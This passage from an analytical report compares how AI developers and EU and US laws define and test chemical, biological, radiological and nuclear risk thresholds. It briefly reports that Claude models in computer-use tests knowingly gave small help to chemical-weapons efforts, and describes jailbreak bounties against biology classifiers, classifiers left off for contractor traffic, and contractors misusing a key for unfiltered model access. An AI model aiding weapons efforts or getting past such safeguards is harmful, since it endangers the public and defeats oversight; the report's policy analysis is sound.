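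Changes to the threshold add to the difficulty. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off Google's CBRN alert, which is meant to go off before a model reaches the threshold. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but later concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on some of the biology questions but did not set off the alert, because Google judged it under version 3.0, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

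### Other developers

By March 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR. Seven named CBRN: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. Meta paired chemical and biological risks, and the South Korean company Naver gave "biochemical" weapons as an example of misuse. Magic, which builds AI for programming, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, named only biological weapons. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, named none of these weapons. OpenAI's change a month later reduced the number naming CBRN to six.

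The table covers the eight companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, using METR's descriptions.

| Developer | Date | Category | Weapon types | How the company qualifies or explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | By March 2025 | CBRN weapons | All four | Rates each capability from low to critical, using descriptions instead of scores |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN weapons proliferation | All four | Sets thresholds where a model could cause severe risks to public safety |
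| Nvidia | By March 2025 | CBRN | All four | Applies categories according to a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use | All four, plus major cyber weapons | Plans to rely on benchmark scores |
| Naver | By March 2025 | Misuse | Biochemical, as an example | Lists misuse beside loss of control |
| G42 | By March 2025 | Biological threats | Biological | Presents an "initial list" of high-stakes capabilities |
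| Magic | By March 2025 | Biological weapons assistance | Biological | Calls it "potentially" a concern, on current understanding |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Malicious use and harmful outputs | None named | Concentrates on risks to its business customers |

Cohere's choice is the easiest to understand because it follows from who the company's customers are. The other developers give some detail on how they use their categories, but METR's comparison includes no argument from them for grouping four weapon types or for choosing just one.

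xAI, the developer of the Grok models, rearranged its categories but never dropped the four types. Its draft counted "major cyber weapons" among weapons of mass destruction, which stretches that label well beyond the United Nations definition of 1948. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) still sorted risks into malicious use and loss of control. By April 2026, the company had a new framework, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had a separate section for CBRN, alongside cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

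Developers whose frameworks include a biological and chemical category don't necessarily test for those risks, and some developers published neither a category nor a test. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025 in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It found that Google gave a moderate level of detail about its biological and chemical tests, and it recorded no such tests for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

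### Which choices came with reasons

Developers have argued more carefully for leaving weapons out than for including them. OpenAI and Meta both explained why they left out nuclear weapons, although Meta took 14 months to do so. Google argued for its biological category in 2024, then widened it without explanation. A company may feel that a broad category needs less defence, because missing a danger is worse than testing for one that turns out to be small. Meta's worry about spreading its efforts too thinly is a fair reply, especially for a company with a small safety team.

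None of these developers argued directly for keeping chemistry with biology. Meta came closest to giving a reason. Its list of enabling capabilities groups graduate-level knowledge of "biology, biochemistry, and chemistry" together as something a less skilled attacker would need. If the same knowledge helps with both kinds of weapon, a single set of tests might cover both. Meta doesn't draw that conclusion, and it separately lists doctoral-level skill in "the relevant sub-specialty" as a requirement, a level at which the two fields have much less in common.

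Google's decision to test all four fields is easier to defend by its results than by the reasons Google gave. The tests produced at least some public evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear risk in late 2025, when OpenAI was reporting capability tests only for biology. Google's experts also consider all the results together, so any of the four fields could put a model over the threshold.

The companies have found it easier to agree on biology alone. In May 2025, a month after OpenAI's change, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, described an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risk. The Forum based this on discussions among its member firms and other biosafety specialists. Companies that disagreed about which weapons to group with biology could therefore still work towards a common standard for biology.

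## Anthropic's change from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic kept all four weapon types in its thresholds for ten months after OpenAI narrowed its category. On 24 February 2026, it replaced those thresholds with two for chemical and biological weapons. Its only explanation for leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons was in a footnote to a separate document. Its published tests centred on biology before and after the change.

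### The CBRN thresholds of 2025

Anthropic already had a CBRN threshold for help to novices, and on 31 March 2025 it added one for help to governments. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, the novice threshold is called CBRN-3 and the government threshold is called CBRN-4.

CBRN-3 kept the 2024 standard of significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic compared what these people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed they had funding and up to a year, but started without specialist expertise. It kept its list of the specific capabilities that worried it confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many were chemical, radiological or nuclear.

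CBRN-4 was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for instance by designing new weapons. It nominally covered all four types of weapon, but Anthropic's working definition covered only biological ones. A model met the definition if it could enable a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic didn't say what the equivalent would be for chemists or nuclear engineers.

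Under this policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, it could no longer confidently show this for Claude Opus 4, so it switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include tighter security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers that block dangerous content in users' messages and the model's answers as they appear. Anthropic decided that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need these protections.

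The published evidence on Opus 4 is about biology. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Claude, while other participants had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Every participant who used Opus 4 still made critical mistakes.

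Opus 4 therefore raised scores to about 2.5 times the control score, below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times. However, the threshold was equivalent to a score of 70%, which was within Opus 4's margin of error of 13 points either way, so the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the capability.

Results in biology thus helped trigger protections for a category covering four types of weapon. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it described the ASL-3 protections against misuse as "primarily about" chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had apparently narrowed its focus well before it renamed the category.

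### The new thresholds

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a complete rewrite. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to release a model that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the research institute GovAI judged it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but it also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

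The industry recommendations include both new thresholds, abbreviated CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new weapons). The table compares them with the thresholds they replaced.

| Version | In force from | Lower threshold: a model can | Upper threshold: a model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | substantially uplift the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states |
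| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | do the same for chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams, with new chemical or biological weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Unchanged | "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 |

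CB-1's phrase about catastrophic damages is new, and it probably affects chemical weapons more than biological ones. CBRN-3 covered any CBRN weapon and had no minimum level of harm. Anthropic doesn't quantify "catastrophic", but elsewhere in the policy it describes catastrophic risks as the most severe harms from AI, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A chemical attack that killed several thousand people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it is unclear whether it would count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy.

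For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least that strong to more uses of its models, and to advise governments on how to detect the most worrying threats early.

### The reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic explains why it narrowed the category in footnote 24 of the February Risk Report, a new kind of document in which it assesses the risk from all its models together. It gives no reason in the announcement of version 3.0 or in the policy's changelog, which only links to the announcement.

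In the footnote, Anthropic says it has decided to focus on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being" because they are most relevant to the risk from AI. Knowledge can speed up their development much more than it can for radiological and nuclear threats, which are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". Anthropic adds that it is working closely with the US Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risk adequately.

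Meta made a similar argument six weeks later, but only for nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's also covers radiological weapons. Anthropic's argument is two sentences long and cites no evidence for the comparison. The arrangement with the Energy Department also became uncertain that same month, after President Trump's order against Anthropic's technology. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company still covers all four weapon types in its legal compliance framework, which is separate from this policy.

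Anthropic doesn't explain in the footnote why it kept chemical weapons with biological ones, but it lists its general criteria for choosing threats in an appendix to the Risk Report. It looks for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI, and scenarios that seem realistic given history. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with another, and gives more priority to threats that come with little warning.

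Chemical weapons do poorly on several of these criteria by Anthropic's account. The Risk Report says that they pose less risk than biological weapons and are less likely to enable a catastrophe of similar size attributable to AI. Anthropic expects that attackers would need many smaller chemical attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give others a chance to detect the attacks before then. It therefore prioritizes biological threats "with pandemic potential" but intends to keep examining chemical ones.

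That passage fits poorly with another on the same page, where Anthropic explains why chemical and biological weapons are a priority. One reason it gives is that an attack might come without early warning signs. This may be true of a single attack with either kind of weapon, but it is a weak reason to prioritize chemical catastrophe if one would have to build up through many smaller attacks.

The criterion of whether work on one threat helps with another might favour including chemistry. If the same classifiers and checks on customers can protect against both kinds of weapon, including chemistry may take little extra work. But Anthropic doesn't make this argument, and its published tests of these protections are mostly about biology.

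### Whether a chemical weapon could reach CB-2

Harm on the scale of COVID-19 is a very high threshold for a chemical weapon. In the Risk Report, Anthropic quotes estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from the pandemic and $13.8 trillion in lost economic output. Both figures are far above OpenAI's minimum for severe harm. If each attack with a new chemical weapon killed 10,000 people, attackers would need 700 attacks to match the lower estimate of deaths, and they would have to produce and deliver a new supply of the chemical for each one.

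The original wording of CB-2 was even more demanding and required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the threshold to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of the pandemic, and it kept this wording in the July version of the policy. The change makes it only slightly easier for chemical weapons to meet the threshold. The policy's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. Such a team might design a new toxic compound, but it would be unlikely to make and deliver enough to kill millions of people.

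Some arguments favour keeping the word "chemical". Anthropic points out that nobody can be very sure of the properties of a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Its COVID-19 footnote refers to consequences, which could include economic damage as well as deaths. Governments also remain interested in chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about one of its Claude models, cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes.

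A chemical attack on the scale of COVID-19 is still hard to imagine. Anthropic gives no example of one, and it seems to find one hard to imagine too, since it expects that a chemical catastrophe would take many attacks. In practice, CB-2 is almost certainly a biological threshold. A model that designed a new nerve agent would be a serious danger, but it probably wouldn't meet CB-2. It might not meet CB-1 either, because CB-1 concerns known weapons.

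### What Anthropic tested in February

Anthropic summarised its tests of CB-1 and CB-2 in two tables in the February Risk Report. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and used another Claude model's result where Opus 4.6 hadn't taken a test or had scored lower. The next table combines the report's two tables.

| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon | CB-1 | 63% with Claude, 25% without (Opus 4) |
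| Expert questioning on known biological weapons | CB-1 | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors remained (Opus 4) |
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.91, above the ASL-3 mark of 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 48%, against 22% for human experts |
| Biology laboratory skills | CB-1 | Above the human baseline in all four parts |
| Creative biology questions | CB-2 | 0.60, against 0.14 for people with doctorates |
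| Computational biology tasks | CB-2 | Passed the lower mark on all six tasks and the upper mark on three |
| Bioinformatics | CB-2 | 0.73, against 0.62 for human experts (Opus 4.5) |
| Expert trial on reconstructing a virus | CB-2 | 5.6 critical failures on average |
| Expert trial on new biological methods | CB-2 | No example concerned every expert, though some concerned a few |
| Expert questioning on new biological weapons | CB-2 | Sped up and broadened research, but rarely gave original insights |
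| Hard problems in biological data analysis | CB-2 | 0.62, against a human baseline of 0.57 |

All twelve tests are biological, but Anthropic describes the CB-1 results as a measure of "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" and writes in its summary that the tests show high levels of "biology and chemistry knowledge". The second description may be partly true, because laboratory biology involves some chemistry, but no test in either table measures knowledge of chemical weapons or the skills needed to make them.

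Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) recounts findings from a separate Anthropic report that month on sabotage by AI models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in certain tests where they operated a computer. In some cases, the models had knowingly given small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. This was evidence that the models were sometimes willing to help, though it didn't establish how useful their help would be. Willingness matters too, so the finding was a good reason to test chemical capability as well.

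Anthropic concluded that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the CB-1 threshold, although it was highly uncertain. It judged that none of its models met CB-2. The CB-2 results look mixed because Opus 4.6 beat human baselines on several automated tests, but people working with Claude still ran into serious problems. Anthropic had decided that an average of at least 1.8 critical failures in the virus reconstruction trial would rule out the capability, and the actual average was about three times that.

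Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". New weapons were the less likely threat but got the higher rating because Anthropic had strong safeguards against misuse for known weapons, while for new ones it relied mainly on the limits of what its models could do. It hadn't extended its classifiers to cover all the uses relevant to CB-2, partly because doing so could block valuable research in the life sciences.

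### The evidence for the safeguards

Much of the case for the CB-1 safeguards also depends on an assumption about biological weapons. Because these weapons take a long time to make, Anthropic expects an attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions and keep working. Anthropic says it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations gave significant help. It gives no similar estimate for chemical weapons, so readers can't judge whether the same assumption is safe to make about those weapons.

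Anthropic also pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding a new universal jailbreak. The program averaged more than 100 active participants a month after May 2025. To earn the money, participants have to get past the classifiers on eight questions, all of them about biology. If they search hard and find few jailbreaks, that is decent evidence that the biological filters are robust, but much weaker evidence that the chemical ones are.

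It isn't clear how far the classifiers cover chemistry. Anthropic says they target the uses described in its threat models, which include chemical weapons, and that it trains its models to refuse requests about both biological and chemical weapons. Yet it calls customers exempt from the filters "bio-classifier-exempt". The company may well filter chemical requests too, but it publishes no separate result for them.

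### Eleven months without filters for contractors

Anthropic later discovered that the classifiers hadn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. It disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

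The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so Anthropic couldn't find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors couldn't have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", the relatively unskilled attackers that the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

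Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written on the platforms during that time to look for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from tests of the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the defence tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

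Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This seems reasonable for biological weapons if its assumption about long projects is right. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic had instructed Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content. If the missing filters also covered chemistry, this review may have overlooked chemical misuse. If the filters didn't cover chemistry, they wouldn't have caught chemical requests anyway, so the gap made no difference to those requests.

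In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed another problem with the platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

These discoveries led Anthropic to revise its earlier risk assessment as well as its safeguards. Anthropic had written the February report while the gap was still open and hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low, and thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

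Anthropic has also published little on actual attempts at chemical misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report's seven subject areas include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not chemical weapons. Anthropic may have found no serious chemical cases, or looked for them less closely.

### The revised threshold and its critics

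The May revision of CB-2 made the threshold easier to reach in one way, because a new weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. It also made the threshold harder to reach, because giving attackers significant help is no longer enough. The model now has to replace expertise that only a small number of people have, perhaps a few hundred in the world, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of them. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could have done with the best AI models of 2023.

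In its changelog, Anthropic says only that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording has some merit, since Anthropic had admitted in February that its tests were hard to connect to the CB-2 threat, and replacing a specialist is a more definite standard than significant help.

The revision also made it easier for Anthropic to say that its models were below the threshold. In August, it wrote that they might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but didn't meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, significant help would have satisfied one of the two main conditions. The models might still not have met the old threshold, because the decision would also have depended on whether the resulting weapon could be far worse than COVID-19.

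In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic was now considering only that path, when a model might instead help experts work much faster or help several moderately skilled people work together. He also complained that companies tend to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thought they should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule, especially when a decision is close. He titled the weapons section "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production", which describes Anthropic's category fairly.

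The timing makes his general complaint more relevant, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic changed CB-2 to suit a particular model. The new wording took effect on 26 May, two days before the company published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The card included a new automated CB-2 test that required the model to design RNA sequences, another biological task.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found no newer automated test for CB-2 than this one. It noted that Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, so the open question is how much the model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside organisations, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

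More human trials would be especially useful, because automated scores are now so high that they are little help in judging whether a model could complete a real project. Anthropic accepted much of this in February, when it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity" because its models pass most of the quick tests, but passing doesn't establish that the danger is high. It had also supported a long laboratory study, but found the results ambiguous and noted that more powerful models tend to appear before such studies finish. Anthropic has not published even quick tests for chemical weapons.

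Under the current policy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's policies, has been able to request an independent review of the Risk Reports since April 2026. It didn't request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so for the next.

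## How European and American law kept all four weapon types

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety policy that sets thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, and a second safety document, written for regulators, that covers all four CBRN types. They needed the second document because the European Union, California and New York kept all four types in rules they adopted after OpenAI had narrowed its own category.

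### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the European market. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, and they call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It binds only companies that sign it, but those that don't must still comply with the Act by other means. The Code dates from 10 July 2025. The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later.

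The Code's four "specified" systemic risks are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It defines CBRN risk as the risk that a model helps to bring about an attack or an accident involving any of the four types. A model could do this by making it much easier for would-be attackers to get started, or by greatly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon or material to using it. The definition is broader than those in most company policies because it covers accidents as well as attacks and sets no minimum number of deaths.

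Signatories must address CBRN risk for every model the Code covers, because it is one of four specified risks that they must always identify. For other risks, they first determine whether the model poses a systemic risk at all. For each risk they identify, they then develop scenarios, run up-to-date tests, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories may use different criteria for some other risk if tiers don't suit it, but not for CBRN.

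The Code treats CBRN as one risk and doesn't expressly require a test or a tier for each type of weapon. A company could argue that tiers based on biology are enough, particularly as the Code calls for effort in proportion to the risk. But the Code also calls for precautions where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. Its examples of test methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", presumably unclassified tasks that stand in for secret ones. Samwald and colleagues had therefore anticipated the difficulty OpenAI gave as its reason for no longer tracking nuclear risk.

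They don't compare the four weapon types or explain why the four belong together. They refer only to general characteristics of systemic risks, the text of the Act and "international approaches", so they may simply have adopted the usual grouping.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as President Biden's order. Most of the duties fall on large developers, which the law defines as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

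The law centres on "catastrophic risk", which the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

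The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers about nuclear weapons contained little that wasn't already on the web, and help of that kind would not count. A developer could also decide that advice alone would not "materially contribute" to a dirty bomb if the attacker's main obstacle was getting radioactive material. So although the law covers all four weapon types, a developer may examine one of them and reasonably conclude that its model poses no catastrophic risk there.

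Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The legislators let the companies choose the thresholds and tests. In their opening findings, they gave "biological attacks" as an example of their concerns and didn't mention the other three types. Biden's order likewise included all four types in its definition but focused mainly on biology.

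The list of weapons is unlikely to change soon. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York adopted California's definition almost word for word when it replaced the text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered "critical harm", which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the phrase "more than fifty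 people" and lists the same four weapon types.

The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's computing and revenue thresholds but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

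Other American lawmakers have followed the same pattern. All the US bills compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, cover CBRN risks. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the state laws may not last, because a draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

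### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the CBRN heading in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer framework that the European Code requires. It covers the Code's four specified risks and copies most of the Code's definition of CBRN risk.

Below the heading, OpenAI mostly repeats what it wrote in 2025. It "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, still prioritizes biological tests, and gives the same reasons for setting nuclear and radiological risks aside for further research.

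OpenAI then sets out three tiers for CBRN. The table compares them with the levels in the Preparedness Framework.

| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Weapon types in the 2026 tier |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | Tier 1: the model offers little more than public sources do, or gives experts minor help | None named |
| High | Tier 2: the model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Biological or chemical |
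| Critical | Tier 3: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a regulated or new threat without human intervention | Any for the expert route, though the example is biological; only biological for the automated route |

Tiers 2 and 3 are close copies of High and Critical. Tier 1 partly restores the lower levels that OpenAI dropped in 2025, but combines the old Low and Medium. A model that gave trained chemists minor help would therefore be in the same tier as one no better than a search engine.

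A model that could help a novice build a dirty bomb doesn't fit any of the tiers. Such help would go well beyond Tier 1, but Tier 2 covers only biological and chemical threats. Tier 3 requires either a new kind of threat or an automated biological one, and a dirty bomb is neither. The same gap exists for known nuclear weapons. OpenAI could reply that it has provided what the Code asks for, which is tiers for CBRN as a whole. This may satisfy the Code's wording, but it's hard to see how a company can use these tiers to judge whether a radiological risk is acceptable.

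OpenAI also describes its response to each level less precisely than before. In the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating stops further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In the new document, OpenAI says in general terms that it won't deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The Code requires signatories to describe the measures needed at each tier, so the longer version sent to the EU's AI Office may be more specific.

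### Fifty deaths or thousands

The two OpenAI documents differ most in the minimum harm they cover. The Frontier Governance Framework's minimum is close to the one in state law and far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

| Document | People harmed | Economic harm | Single incident required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
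| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |

Suppose a small group with basic technical training gets detailed help from a model, makes a known chemical weapon and releases it in a crowded building. The attack kills 200 people and causes $300 million in damage. The group could not have found the same help elsewhere.

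The attack is well above the Frontier Governance Framework's minimum because it killed 200 people in one incident. It also meets California's definition, so the developer would have to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the same attack is not severe harm unless the dead and gravely injured together number in the thousands, because the damage is far below hundreds of billions of dollars.

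OpenAI would probably still treat the model the same way under both documents. A model that could give a novice this kind of help would be in Tier 2 and also appear to meet the High threshold, which names known chemical threats without giving a number of deaths. The difference matters more when OpenAI chooses which dangers to track, because a capability qualifies only if at least one plausible scenario leads to severe harm. If the worst plausible chemical attack killed 200 people, chemical weapons alone would fail that test, but they would easily be serious enough for the legal definition.

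Because the law requires the deaths to come from a single incident, harm can also meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting the legal one. A hundred separate attacks that each killed 30 people would cause 3,000 deaths, enough for severe harm if OpenAI added them together, but no single attack would reach the legal minimum for deaths.

OpenAI's figure is slightly narrower than California's because it leaves out serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 300 would meet both states' definitions but would not reach OpenAI's figure. OpenAI presents the figure as only one part of its definition, so the company might still count such an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

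The economic part of the definition could cover radiological weapons. A dirty bomb might kill few people, but contaminating a business district could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The argument that radiological weapons kill too few people to matter is therefore weaker under the state laws than under OpenAI's voluntary policy.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers all four CBRN types, cyber offence, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating models. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, which brought its list closer to the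 European Code's.

When Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy in February 2026, it had already covered them in a separate document for two months. A footnote to the current policy explains that Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, and handles SB 53's definition elsewhere. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the risks it prioritizes most rather than expand it to cover every legal duty. The attack with 200 deaths would probably fall below the policy's standard but would clearly exceed the law's, much as it does for OpenAI.

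Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its compliance framework must publish a justification within 30 days, and the Code requires signatories to record how and why they changed their frameworks. A company that keeps its voluntary policy separate can probably narrow it without triggering either rule. Anthropic gave its reason for the February change in a footnote to a different report, and OpenAI left several changes out of its 2025 change log, but neither company could handle changes to a compliance framework that way.

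Google DeepMind had less to reconcile with the law because its Frontier Safety Framework already used CBRN as a category. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) found that Google had not described a formal method for choosing its risk areas, but its use of CBRN matches the legal category. Google's threshold also applies to all four weapon types, unlike OpenAI's Tier 2.

A company can also adopt the legal heading but cover fewer weapons under it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the European Code, has a CBRN section whose only tier covers chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. METR leaves out nuclear weapons because the materials are extremely hard to get, and radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people. Its only citation for the second point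 is a Wikipedia article, and a tier based on deaths alone leaves out the economic damage a dirty bomb could do. METR warns that the template may not fully follow the Code.

### Whether the law has led to more testing

Most of the nuclear and radiological tests that AI companies have made public began before these rules existed. Anthropic started working with the US nuclear security agency in April 2024, and Google was already testing models in both fields that May. OpenAI published its results for o1 in December 2024 and had stopped reporting such tests by April 2025, before the Code appeared. The new rules may be part of the reason Google kept testing all four fields.

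The two companies that narrowed their voluntary policies don't appear to have published any new nuclear or radiological capability results since SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra in its biological and chemical category were all biological. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading for its conclusions on CBRN risks, but the twelve weapons tests in that month's Risk Report were all biological. In its summary for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions protections against chemical and biological misuse only.

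Some testing may have taken place out of public view. Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office all relevant test results for a model, with at least five random samples from each test, but has to publish at most a summary. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of CBRN harm, and it may have given European officials an estimate for nuclear harm that it has not released.

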